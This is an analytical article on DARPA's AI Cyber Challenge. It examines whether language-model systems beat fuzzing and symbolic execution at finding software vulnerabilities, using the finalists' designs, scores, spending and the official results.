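# Do language-model systems beat fuzzing and symbolic execution at finding software vulnerabilities? The evidence from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

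## The contest, its rules and its official results

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition for software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software with no human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched it in 2023 and announced the winner in August 2025. ARPA-H, its counterpart for health, joined in 2024. DARPA calls such software a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Builders of earlier systems relied mainly on two techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. AIxCC added large language models (LLMs), with free credits from the companies that make them. This raised the question of whether LLMs find vulnerabilities better than the older tools or only help those tools. Just before the results came out, Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, asked in *AIxCC finals* (2025) whether LLMs would supplant traditional tools or supplement them.

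The contest seemed able to settle the question because the seven finalists worked on the same code with equal budgets, and DARPA tested their submissions by running them. It is less clear what competitors had expected. In the DARPA podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, recalled that competitors had expected traditional program analysis to win and then discovered how much AI could add. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, gave nearly the opposite account after the 2024 semifinal. It had begun with language models and static analysis (examining code without running it), and turned towards fuzzing once it understood the rules.

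### Fuzzing, symbolic execution and a bug behind a checksum

For example, a small program might read image files whose first four bytes hold a checksum, a number computed from all the bytes after it. The fifth byte gives the length of a caption, and the program copies that many bytes into a 64-byte space in memory without checking that they fit. A file with a 200-byte caption and a correct checksum makes the program write past the end of that space. If the checksum is wrong, the program stops before it reaches the caption.

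Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and keeping those that reach new code or crash it. A fuzzer might start from a valid image and change bytes at random, but almost any change makes the checksum wrong. A random four-byte value is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. At 10,000 runs a second, that is one file past the check every five days or so. Nor does the fuzzer get warmer as it goes, because a near miss takes the same path through the code as a wild guess. (Practical fuzzers have ways round simple checks like this one. Some copy values that the program compares into the input, and testers often switch checksums off.)

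Symbolic execution treats the input as unknowns and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. Here, a solver can find an input whose first four bytes equal the checksum of the rest and whose fifth byte exceeds 64. But the number of paths grows quickly, and thirty independent yes-or-no branches give more than a billion. Concolic execution limits the work by following one concrete run at a time. Suppose the run uses a file whose caption length has been changed to 200. The tool records the checksum that the program computes, solves for the four stored bytes that would match it, and passes the corrected file to a fuzzer. Engineers call this combination of concolic execution and fuzzing a hybrid fuzzer.

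A language model can instead read the source code, identify the checksum routine, and write a short script that builds a file with an overlong caption and the right checksum. This requires no search if the model has interpreted the code correctly, but only running the program on the file will show whether it has.

Such a run also needs a harness and a sanitizer. A harness is a small program that feeds an input to the part of the code under test, in this case the image reader. A sanitizer is code added to the program that stops it when a given kind of error occurs. Without a sanitizer, writing one byte too many in C may do no visible harm. Java prevents most memory errors of this sort, so its sanitizers detect other problems, such as an input that makes the program execute a command. The file with the 200-byte caption is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers the bug but need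 not be a working exploit.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that enables a crash reachable through a harness. A system that identified the faulty line and explained the mistake earned no discovery points until it produced an input that caused the crash. Team Atlanta thought that this requirement "significantly discourages the adoption of LLMs in finding bugs", because spotting a bug is far easier than triggering it, while a fuzzer that finds a bug almost always already has the input that triggers it. The team was writing about the semifinal and the weaker models of 2024, but the final kept the same definition, which favored fuzzers. The definition also excluded false alarms, which would otherwise have inflated the results of any system that guessed freely.

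### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to AIxCC

DARPA had run an earlier contest between machines, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven systems competed over 96 rounds, according to the event record in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the winner. The organisers had written custom software that nobody had analysed before. DARPA's *CGC* explains that they ran it on a purpose-built network with no outside connection. Each machine had to patch its own copies of the software and find weaknesses in its opponents' copies before the opponents patched them.

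Those programs came as binaries, compiled code without the source, for a simplified operating system with very few ways to interact with the outside. That made them much easier to model symbolically than ordinary software. The machine with the highest attack score combined a fuzzer with a symbolic-execution engine, but success in attack did not decide the event. According to Team Atlanta, systems that concentrated on keeping their services available tended to score higher than those that fixed bugs, because exploitation was so hard. A machine could also block a whole class of attacks by adding a generic guard to every function, without locating the bug.

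AIxCC replaced the artificial binaries with the source code of real C and Java projects, and required teams to trigger a crash rather than write an exploit. Patching a bug earned more points than finding one. The organisers injected most of the bugs into the projects for the contest. One project was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and its maintainer describes in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) how he later looked up what they had done to his code. Teams could no longer attack rivals directly, but one team's proof of vulnerability (PoV) could expose a hole in another team's patch.

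Three of the finalist teams had ties to the 2016 contest. Tyler Nighswander of Theori had been on the winning team, and many members of Team Atlanta had worked on Crspy, another of the seven machines that competed. Shellphish had taken third place with Mechanical Phish. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025) traces Shellphish back to a 2005 hacking collective. So several of the people deciding how far to trust language models had expertise in the older techniques.

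### The 2025 final

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, and DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven that advanced to the final. The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of it in *SoK*, using the official database and all seven finalists' codebases. Most of these researchers had competed, the largest group for Team Atlanta, and others came from the organisers. They therefore had unusual access, but also an interest in how the competition is portrayed.

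The systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 48 scored tasks from 24 open-source projects. Sixteen tasks were full-mode, which meant searching the whole repository, and 32 were delta-mode, in which only the effects of one code change counted. The tasks contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, basing them on past bugs, so that they could not be in any language model's training data. A few were real bugs found during preparation. Some tasks had no injected bug and were included only for finding zero-days, which are real vulnerabilities unknown to the maintainers.

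Every scored task came with harnesses in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. Teams therefore did not have to work out where untrusted data enters a program, which is normally a large part of the work. DARPA did not score five other tasks, which had no harness.

Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits, but none used its full allowance of either. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* includes award-stage slides from the programme manager, Carney, that put total spending at $359,000. Of this, $82,000 went on models and the rest, more than three-quarters, on cloud computing. The teams used models from mid-2025, and Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were among the most used.

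### How DARPA scored the systems

A system could earn points in four ways on each task:

| Submission | Full value | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | Crash the program reliably through a harness |
| Patch | 6 | Remove a vulnerability and pass the functional tests |
| SARIF assessment | 1 | Judge correctly whether a static-analysis warning, in the standard SARIF format, was valid |
| Bundle | up to 7, or the same amount as a loss | Link the PoV, patch and warning that concern the same bug |

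The first three lost value steadily, falling to half at the deadline, so a PoV submitted halfway through the window earned 1.5 points. Bundling a PoV with a patch earned a bonus of half their combined value, and including the correct SARIF report added up to 3 more points. A system that immediately found a bug, fixed it and bundled the PoV with the patch earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, compared with 2 for a system that only found the bug.

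A patch counted as fixing a bug only if it stopped every crash that any team or the organisers had produced for that bug. In the final, unlike the semifinal, a system could submit a patch without having its own PoV.

DARPA then scaled each task's points by an accuracy multiplier:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of a system's counted submissions on that task that were correct. For three values of r it works out as follows:

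- r = 0.9: 1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999, a loss of 0.01%
- r = 0.5: 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, a loss of about 6%
- r = 0.4: 1 − 0.6^4 = 0.8704, a loss of about 13%

A system could be wrong half the time and still keep nearly 94% of its points, which left plenty of room for informed guessing. Repeat PoVs for the same bug were not penalized, but surplus patches counted as errors.

### The ranking

These are the figures from Carney's scoreboard. The discovery and patch columns give points before the multiplier, and r covers the whole round.

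| Place | Team | Final score | Discovery points | Patch points | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 91% |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 89% |
| 3 | Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 44% |
| 4 | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 54% |
| 5 | Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 95% |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 89% |
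| 7 | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 43% |

The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Discovery scores matter more than final scores for comparing how well the systems find vulnerabilities, and the teams rank differently on them. Discovery made up only about a fifth of Team Atlanta's total. 42-b3yond-6ug, whose system relied mainly on fuzzing, came second on discovery and sixth overall.

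### What DARPA and ARPA-H concluded

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the injected vulnerabilities and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, at a cost of about $152 per task. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* gives the same counts and presents them as evidence that AI can help protect hospitals. Neither agency claimed that language models had beaten fuzzers. In both announcements, Carney spoke of the value of combining AI with other defensive techniques. In the DARPA podcast, he added that the scoreboard fairly recorded performance in the contest but was a poor guide to what the systems could do. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* makes public the code of all seven systems, the challenges and the scoring software.

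Sources give two sets of percentages for the same results, 54 vulnerabilities found and 43 patched. On stage, Carney gave 77% found and 61% patched, based on a total of 70 known vulnerabilities. DARPA later recounted the total as 63, so its announcement now gives 86% and 68%, although the podcast of late September still used 70. The body of the announcement wrongly describes the 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified", which would be 80% (43 of 54). The editor's note beneath it correctly gives 68% as the share of all 63.

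Comparisons with the semifinal need the same care. Systems there found 22 of 59 vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%), in about two hours on average. The share of all bugs present that systems patched rose from 25% in the semifinal to 68% in the final, while the share of found bugs that they patched rose from 68% to 80%, so much of the gain in patching came from finding more bugs. It is impossible to tell from these totals how much of the gain in finding came from better models, because budgets, projects, patch rules and harness formats changed too. Team Atlanta had the impression that no system worked properly on the Linux kernel in the semifinal, and the final did not include the kernel.

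Carney's slide defines the $152 as the cost of one success, whether a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle. It cannot be the cost per task, because seven systems on 53 tasks make 371 attempts, and $359,000 divided among them is nearly $970 each. At $152 each, $359,000 would cover some 2,360 successes, but the tables of Zhang and colleagues add up to only about 590 distinct submissions, right and wrong. The larger number presumably includes repeats, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single bug. Team Atlanta's results might give a more useful figure. It spent about $103,000 and produced 43 distinct PoVs, or roughly $2,400 per PoV, including the cost of its patches. That is still cheap next to the upper end of the bug bounties with which DARPA compared the $152, but it is some sixteen times the advertised price.

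### How many real bugs?

Counts of the real, previously unknown bugs also differ. DARPA announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Maintainers had found and fixed one of the C bugs in parallel. The slides marked the tally as provisional, pending disclosure to the projects. Zhang and colleagues later used the full database to count 25 distinct vulnerabilities in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Every team found at least one.

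The highest count, 27, comes from the follow-up. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security reviews, hired the firm Ada Logics to check candidate vulnerabilities before anyone contacted the maintainers. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics reproduced all 27 on its list. The increase from 18 to 25 is what one would expect as analysis continued. Nobody has explained the increase from 25 to 27, though a different rule for merging duplicates would be enough to explain it.

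However, a reproducible crash is not always a security problem. Some of the 27 lay outside what the projects regard as a threat. Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tells its users to expect any type of exception when they process a file, so an exception alone is not a vulnerability there. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the others, which the project had not yet fixed. Some had disappeared through code changes before Ada Logics got to them. A likely reason, according to Woeste, is that the teams had given the projects new harnesses before triage finished, and those harnesses found the same bugs again. If so, conventional fuzzing could find at least some of the real bugs once a suitable harness existed, and the counts of 18, 25 or 27 are weaker evidence of abilities unique to language models than they might seem.

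## How the finalists divided the work between language models and fuzzers

All seven finalists ran fuzzers and used language models to write patches, but they disagreed over how to find the bugs. Zhang and colleagues describe two routes to a PoV in the teams' code. In the first, a fuzzer searches and a model helps, usually by writing starting inputs. In the second, a model picks out suspicious code and writes an input meant to crash it, and the harness only checks whether it does. Most teams built both, but they still had to decide which to put more effort into and how far to trust a model's judgment that no crash had confirmed.

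### RoboDuck: language models at every stage

Theori gave models a part in every stage of RoboDuck and kept fuzzing and static analysis as backup. Theori (2025) gives three reasons: this was the most exciting kind of system to build, models already looked promising on security tasks in 2023, and the system would improve "for free" as models did. Engineers who want more from a fuzzer have to improve the fuzzer, whereas Theori could swap in the next model. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) grants that a "fuzzing-first" system could compete. The team wanted to know whether agents could go further by copying the way human researchers work. (An agent here is a model running in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step.)

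RoboDuck starts with far more suspected bugs than it can examine. On C code it runs Infer, a static analyser that reports every operation it cannot prove safe. Theori put Infer's false-positive rate at about 99.9%, or one real bug in a thousand reports. Language models also read the code, either one function at a time or in large batches of related files, and report suspected bugs. In delta-mode, an agent reads only the code change and produces far fewer false alarms.

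RoboDuck filters the reports in two stages. First, a model labels each report "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. RoboDuck computes a score between 0 and 1 from the probabilities the model gives the labels over several samples, at about $0.001 per report. Only the top fifth go to an agent that browses the source, judges whether the report is valid and works out what would trigger the bug, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, the scoring costs $10 and the agent's checks cost $1,000. Sending every report to the agent would cost $5,000, more than five times what each task would get if the $50,000 model budget were split equally among the 53 tasks. Theori also capped the spending on each task.

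RoboDuck sends surviving reports to a PoV agent and a patching agent at the same time. The PoV agent works with an input encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values into the bytes a harness expects. For the image reader described earlier, the encoder would take a caption and add the length and the checksum, so the PoV agent would only have to choose a caption that is too long. Another agent writes the encoder and tests it separately, and RoboDuck reuses it for every suspected bug behind the same harness. The PoV agent asks other agents questions instead of reading source code or running a debugger itself, and their short answers keep irrelevant text out of its context. Three copies of the PoV agent run in parallel on different models until one causes a crash. RoboDuck then tests the patch against that PoV and starts patching again if the patch fails.

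Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) includes the logs for a real bug in FreeRDP, an open-source remote-desktop program that the organisers used in a practice round. Infer had flagged a possible integer overflow in code that reads information about a client's monitors, but its report gave little beyond the line number. The PoV agent identified which harness could reach that line and began to build a message, but FreeRDP kept rejecting it early. A debugging agent traced the rejection to a missing protocol identifier and explained where it belonged. RoboDuck had a working PoV after 40 minutes and about $4.25 of model use.

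Theori had also run libFuzzer, the default OSS-Fuzz fuzzer for C, on this code for many hours on many cores, starting from OSS-Fuzz's own inputs, but libFuzzer never found the bug. Theori saw that part of the program run only when a model had written the input. This is good evidence that a model can reach code that a basic fuzzer misses, but Theori picked the example from more than a hundred gigabytes of logs. In other test runs, RoboDuck spotted the same bug several times but rarely triggered it.

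In another example, similar to the checksum problem, Theori planted a backdoor in Apache Tomcat, a Java web server, that opened only if the SHA-256 hash of some data began with a certain value. A script can compute hashes until one fits, and RoboDuck's agents solved it. Fuzzing was still useful to RoboDuck, which passes the PoV agent's failed attempts to the fuzzer. In some cases, the fuzzer used them to crash the target before the agent did.

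RoboDuck also submits patches for suspected bugs that it has never triggered. This could help with bugs that are hard to trigger but relatively easy to patch, which is how the organisers' notes describe a backdoor they hid in FreeRDP, though RoboDuck did manage to trigger that one. According to Trail of Bits, Theori allowed up to two such patches for every patch backed by a PoV. Zhang and colleagues found that the code also waits at least 45 minutes and checks how well the PoV-backed patches have done before submitting any without a PoV.

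### FuzzingBrain: many attempts by many models

The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, led from Texas A&M University, relied on models at least as heavily but built a much simpler system, FuzzingBrain. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu et al., 2025) describes 23 strategies, ten for PoVs and 13 for patches, each a standalone Python script. The most basic one gives a model the code change and the harness source, tells it that the change introduces a vulnerability, and asks for a script that writes a crashing input. FuzzingBrain runs the script and feeds the result to the harness. If nothing crashes, it returns the output to the model with a record of which branches the program took. A model gets up to five tries before the next model takes over.

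Other strategies vary this loop by requesting five inputs at a time, naming a class of weakness to look for, or supplying a path of function calls from the harness to the changed code. When there is no code change to start from, static analysis lists the functions that the harness can reach, and models rank them by how suspicious they look. With the image reader, a model would probably have to get both the checksum and the caption right in one script, because no shared encoder handles the format. FuzzingBrain compensates by making many attempts on about 100 virtual machines.

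Sheng and colleagues ran libFuzzer alongside their language models, in a shared folder where it could pick up the models' inputs that had nearly worked. Trail of Bits described the fuzzing as a fallback for when the models failed, which is not quite right, and put the share of the team's PoVs that came from model reasoning at about 90%. In the practice rounds, the models found nearly all the PoVs and libFuzzer contributed one or two. This result is weak evidence about models versus fuzzers in general, because the team ran a single basic fuzzer and put its effort elsewhere. For the final, it limited libFuzzer to half of each task's time. The team thinks it probably missed bugs by leaving out stronger fuzzers.

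FuzzingBrain also provides the nearest thing to a test of Theori's "for free" argument. In *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues compared their system's results with different models on 19 delta-mode challenges. It produced 12 PoVs and 7 patches with GPT-4o, from 2024, and 18 PoVs and 19 patches with Claude Sonnet 4, released a year later. So a system of this kind gained a great deal from better models, at least on small code changes. Five other models also reached 18 PoVs, so the test was too easy to separate the best ones.

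Language models wrote more than 90% of the system's code, about 50,000 lines each of Go and Python. This let a small team build quickly but made debugging harder, because nobody knew the code well.

If FuzzingBrain has no PoV after half the time, it tries to patch without one. It gives a model the changed functions, or the most suspicious ones in a full-mode task, and runs a fuzzer on the patched program for 60 seconds. If nothing crashes, FuzzingBrain can submit the patch, and it can do this up to three times per task. This check is weak because a minute of fuzzing may well miss the bug even in the unpatched program.

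### Buttercup, ARTIPHISHELL and BugBuster: models in support of fuzzers

Trail of Bits began from the view that conventional analysis and language models are good at different things. Its paper *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) describes the approach as dividing the problem and using the best technique for each part. In its system, Buttercup, many fuzzers run short campaigns and share the inputs that reach new code. Language models write Python programs that generate seeds, the inputs fuzzers start from. Some seeds help start fuzzing a harness, and others target a function that the fuzzers have not covered well.

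How much a seed helps depends on the format. A model could easily write a script that produces valid images for the image reader, and these would pass the checksum, but the checksum would no longer match once the fuzzer changed a byte. Many formats have no such check, and for those a valid seed is a far better start than random bytes. For harder cases, Buttercup also has a model look for vulnerabilities and write PoVs itself. Trail of Bits describes this as its most expensive model task, because the model has to explore the code thoroughly and test its hypotheses.

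Models also write Buttercup's patches, but ordinary code mostly controls the order of work. One agent finds the root cause, others choose a fix and write it, and another examines what went wrong if the fix fails. Buttercup never submits a patch without a PoV. Its developers preferred GPT-4.1. According to Zhang and colleagues, they avoided expensive reasoning models because they believed that mid-tier models are enough once engineers have divided the problem well. Similarly, Team Atlanta often got better results from the small GPT-4o-mini than from larger models.

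Shellphish tried more techniques than any other team. Zhang and colleagues count 53 components in its system, ARTIPHISHELL, while the ACTION AI Institute, whose members helped build it, counts more than 60 specialised agents. One distinctive component, which Trail of Bits admired, is Grammar Guy. It uses a language model to write a grammar, a set of rules for producing valid inputs such as SQL queries. The fuzzer generates inputs from the grammar, and the model revises it based on which code the inputs failed to reach. This process used a sizeable part of the team's model budget.

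ARTIPHISHELL was also the only system in which models changed how a fuzzer measures progress. Normally a fuzzer treats a nearly correct checksum the same as a random one. A model can add code to the image reader to report how many of the four checksum bytes match. The fuzzer could then keep an input with one correct byte and work on the next, which in principle reduces the search from billions of tries to about a thousand.

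Shellphish did not submit patches without PoVs either. ARTIPHISHELL's code checks patches by rebuilding the program, rerunning the PoVs, running functional tests, getting a model's assessment and fuzzing for a few minutes. These checks are sensible, but none is a proof that would justify the ACTION AI Institute's description of the fixes as "mathematically sound".

BugBuster, from 42-b3yond-6ug, stayed closest to conventional fuzzing. In *Two-year Recap* (2025), lkmidas, a core member of the team, traces this to the semifinal, where the system scored nothing on some projects because of build errors. The team's mentor, Xinyu Xing, argued for methods the team knew would work. Several members wanted to try something newer, but the team settled on "Keep It Simple & Stable".

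BugBuster uses a large custom fuzzer for C, OSS-Fuzz's standard fuzzers for both languages, and directed fuzzers for delta-mode. The directed fuzzers concentrate on the call paths from the harness to the changed functions, which static analysis traces. Models write seed scripts, help choose old test files for an unfamiliar project, judge SARIF reports and write patches, but they do not write PoVs. For the image reader, a model might supply valid images, but a fuzzer would have to find the overlong caption. BugBuster starts patching only after a crash, so it produces no patches without PoVs.

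Trail of Bits praised the team's "super patches", which could fix several seemingly unrelated bugs at once. The process sounds more ordinary in lkmidas's account. BugBuster tests each patch against the crashes that led to the other patches. If two patches each stop the other's crash, BugBuster treats the two bugs as one and submits a single patch.

Lacrosse updated a nearly ten-year-old system in which a central program assigns work to hundreds of fuzzing agents. It added language models that describe crashes, write seeds and patches, and suggest bugs to patch without a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

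### Atlantis: independent systems and three levels of trust

Team Atlanta included any technique that found something the others missed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes separate bug finders for C, for Java and for both languages. On every task, the multi-language finder ran alongside the specialised one. The C finder combines several fuzzers and makes heavy changes to how a project compiles, which is powerful but can break. The multi-language finder avoids such changes and uses language models much more. The Java finder focuses on reaching dangerous operations, such as a call that runs an SQL statement. The teams behind these finders shared as little as possible, so that if one finder failed, the others would keep working.

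Team Atlanta distinguishes three levels of trust in models:

- "LLM-augmented" parts are ordinary tools with a model's help. A model might write a few valid images as seeds, and the fuzzer carries on as usual.
- "LLM-opinionated" parts use a model's guess as a hint. A model might describe the image format, including how to compute the checksum, and a generator then produces thousands of images with correct checksums and varied captions. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false PoV.
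- "LLM-driven" parts leave the whole job to the model, which explores the code and writes the image with the overlong caption itself.

The middle level gets round the weakness of plain seeds, because the generator recomputes the checksum every time it changes the caption.

Existing tools for concolic execution, such as SymCC for C and SWAT for Java, could not handle projects as large as those in AIxCC, so the team spent a great deal of effort adapting and extending such tools. It cites this experience as a practical reason for keeping program analysis, concluding that "AI alone isn't enough". But the effort does not by itself show that the tools found bugs the models would have missed.

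In the logs that Kim and colleagues analysed, the multi-language finder, which used language models the most, produced 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed verification. The C finder produced 18 and the Java finder 15. On Java projects alone, the Java finder led the multi-language finder by 15 to 8. The logs were incomplete, some of these PoVs were probably duplicates, and the multi-language finder had twice the model budget of either specialised finder. It also used fuzzers and concolic execution, so its overall lead cannot be credited to models alone.

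An ensemble helps only if there is a reliable way to separate its correct results from its mistakes, since each method adds both. This is easy in bug finding, because an input either crashes the program or does not. Patches are harder to judge. Atlantis reruns the PoV on the patched program, but a patch can stop the crash without fixing the bug. In Java, for example, it could catch every exception at the program's entry point and carry on. Functional tests detect only some of these false fixes.

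This is also why Team Atlanta switched off Atlantis's ability to make patches without PoVs, after a long debate and tests on an internal benchmark. Without a PoV, the patching agents would have lost their main check. Zhang and colleagues count eight patching agents in the submitted code, including two public coding agents, Aider and SWE-Agent. Team Atlanta counts six and says it could not run many more because checking one patch on a large project takes minutes or even hours.

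### Do the labels match the code?

Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven systems had agents that used models to craft PoVs directly. Theori had written earlier, in August 2025, that no other team had chosen to do this. That may have been a reasonable guess at the time, but the code does not support it. FuzzingBrain's basic strategy, like Theori's RoboDuck, can also produce a PoV without fuzzing.

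Trail of Bits sorted the systems into three groups before the results came out. It relied on interviews with each team, had not seen its rivals' code, and called the grouping a "best guess". The table shows those labels, the code study's findings, and each team's policy on patches without a PoV.

| System | Trail of Bits' label | Agent that writes PoVs | Concolic execution | Patches without a PoV |
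|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Hybrid | Yes | Yes | Possible, but switched off |
| Buttercup | Traditional tools plus AI | Yes | No | Never |
| RoboDuck | AI-first | Yes | No | After at least 45 minutes |
| FuzzingBrain | AI-first | Yes | No | After half the time |
| ARTIPHISHELL | Traditional tools plus AI | Yes | No | Never |
| BugBuster | Hybrid | No | No | Never |
| Lacrosse | Traditional tools plus AI | No | No | 30 minutes before the deadline |

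BugBuster fits its label, "hybrid", worst. Trail of Bits called BugBuster a hybrid and its own system, Buttercup, an enhancement of traditional tools, even though BugBuster used models less in bug finding. The same article classed BugBuster under traditional fuzzing when it described how the systems produce PoVs. The Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), however, presents Buttercup as a hybrid. The word seems to mean little more than that a system uses both language models and traditional tools, which all seven finalists do.

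The code study is a better guide, although it records which features were switched on, not how many bugs each one found, and only three of the seven teams had time to confirm their profiles. It is still enough to rule out a simple comparison of scores between "LLM-first" and "fuzzing" teams. RoboDuck and Buttercup had different priorities, but both ran standard fuzzers, used models to write inputs for them, and had agents that wrote PoVs directly.

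Only Atlantis used symbolic execution, in concolic form, with an engine based on SymCC for C and a new one for Java. Theori and Shellphish both left it out despite their experience from 2016, perhaps because it is hard to make the technique work on large projects in limited time. Nobody ran Atlantis in the final without its concolic engines, so we can't tell from the result how much they added.

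## What decided the scores, and what the bugs themselves show

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in scores came from stability, or how consistently each system kept running. They divide the 143 hours into seven phases, each with its own batch of tasks, and track the teams' scores across them. Atlantis stayed active throughout. Buttercup was competitive until phase 3 and RoboDuck until phase 4, and after that neither gained much. Lacrosse contributed only in the early phases.

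Members of Team Atlanta led this study, and its conclusion reflects well on the team, which had made robustness its first priority. But the scores by phase come from DARPA's database, and the study also reports that the team's own system, Atlantis, did nothing on Apache POI except signal that it was still running. POI contained seven of the 23 Java bugs.

### Why systems stalled

The most likely cause of both stalls is Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code, which arrived in phase 3. Its compiled files needed about 1 TB of disk, enough to crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. One build of its 47 harnesses takes up 20.9 GB, so the terabyte presumably includes nearly fifty copies. In RoboDuck's logs, models were also still working on phase 1 projects in phase 3, which suggests that the system was not clearing away finished tasks. The cause remains uncertain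 because the teams chose which logs to send to the organisers. Wireshark certainly mattered to the scores, because it contained 12 of the 63 bugs. A system that found, fixed and bundled all 12 immediately could earn up to 144 points, compared with the 173 points by which Atlantis beat Buttercup.

Faults like these have little to do with how much a team relied on language models. In the second practice round, a problem with the length of a filename stopped Buttercup after three of 18 tasks. When Trail of Bits later repeated the round, Buttercup succeeded on all 18. In the final, Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, and Shellphish had set ARTIPHISHELL's model budget incorrectly.

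Team Atlanta had told Atlantis, the winning system, not to patch files with "fuzz" in their path, so that it would leave the harnesses alone. Hours before the deadline, a test project appeared with "ossfuzz" in its name, and the rule would have blocked every patch to it. None of the projects in the final had such a name. If they had, Atlantis could have lost its patch and bundle points, which made up more than three-quarters of its total.

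BugBuster lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches. Its builders had put stability before novelty, but lkmidas recalls that they added the components for choosing and submitting patches very close to the deadline, with little time for testing. Trail of Bits earned about 1.9 patch points for every discovery point. At that rate, BugBuster would have had 135 patch points instead of 14, enough to come second even without more bundles. By this rough calculation, a system built around conventional fuzzing could easily have finished above both Buttercup and RoboDuck.

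### The accuracy penalty

Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits until DARPA applied the accuracy multiplier. The four categories on Carney's scoreboard add up to 227.0 points for Theori and 220.0 for Trail of Bits. The multiplier cut Theori's score by 16.3 points to 210.7, and Trail of Bits' by only 0.6 to 219.4. Falling behind Trail of Bits cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. Before it had the data to check, Trail of Bits (2025) suspected that accuracy had secured its second place.

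Team Atlanta estimated Theori's penalty by putting its overall accuracy of 44% into the formula, which gives a cut of 9.6%. The real cut was 7.2%, because DARPA applied the formula to each task separately and Theori's errors were clustered. If only one in five submissions on a task is correct, the multiplier is 1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59, which reduces 12 points to about 7, but those errors don't lower the team's scores on other tasks.

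Only 32% of Theori's patches and 23% of FuzzingBrain's counted as correct. Team Atlanta attributed the low rates to patching without a PoV, although it was impressed that Theori had produced three correct patches that way. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the systems generated patches in parallel and did not remove enough duplicates. A surplus patch counted as an error even if it worked, so the 32% is a poor measure of how often Theori's models misdiagnosed a bug.

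### Discovery points and spending

Discovery points exclude the effect of the patching errors but not of the stalls. The table shows each team's discovery points after the accuracy penalty, along with its spending, using figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Discovery, C | Discovery, Java | Spent on models | Spent on cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
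| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 31.4 | 16.5 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 | $600 | $7,100 |

BugBuster came second with 70.1 points in total and spent $1,100 on model use. The two LLM-first systems, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, led on Java but beat only Lacrosse on C. One would expect this if fuzzers are better at finding memory errors in C and models are better at finding the logical mistakes more common in Java.

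However, the failures distort the comparison for both Java and C. Atlantis might well have led on Java if it had worked on POI. RoboDuck lost chances mainly in C when it stalled, because 22 of the 23 Java bugs came in the first two phases, while at least 14 of the 40 C bugs came in phase 3 or later. FuzzingBrain is the better test because the study reports no such stall for it, and it did just as badly on C. Its builders had put little effort into fuzzing, so the pattern is probably real, though weaker than the table suggests.

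Trail of Bits called its model use "money well-spent" and pointed out that the top two teams had spent the most on models. Ranking all seven teams by model spending reproduces the final standings, except that Theori and FuzzingBrain swap places. But models wrote the patches, and patches and bundles brought in most of the points, so model spending could track the final score without helping much to find bugs. Teams also stopped spending on models when their systems stopped working, which helps to explain why Lacrosse spent only $600 on them.

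The link between model spending and score is much weaker for discovery alone. BugBuster earned a third more discovery points than Buttercup with about a twentieth of the model spending. Total spending per discovery point, which includes the cost of patching, was nearly the same for BugBuster ($568) and RoboDuck ($586), although their designs are almost opposite.

### Were the injected bugs too crude?

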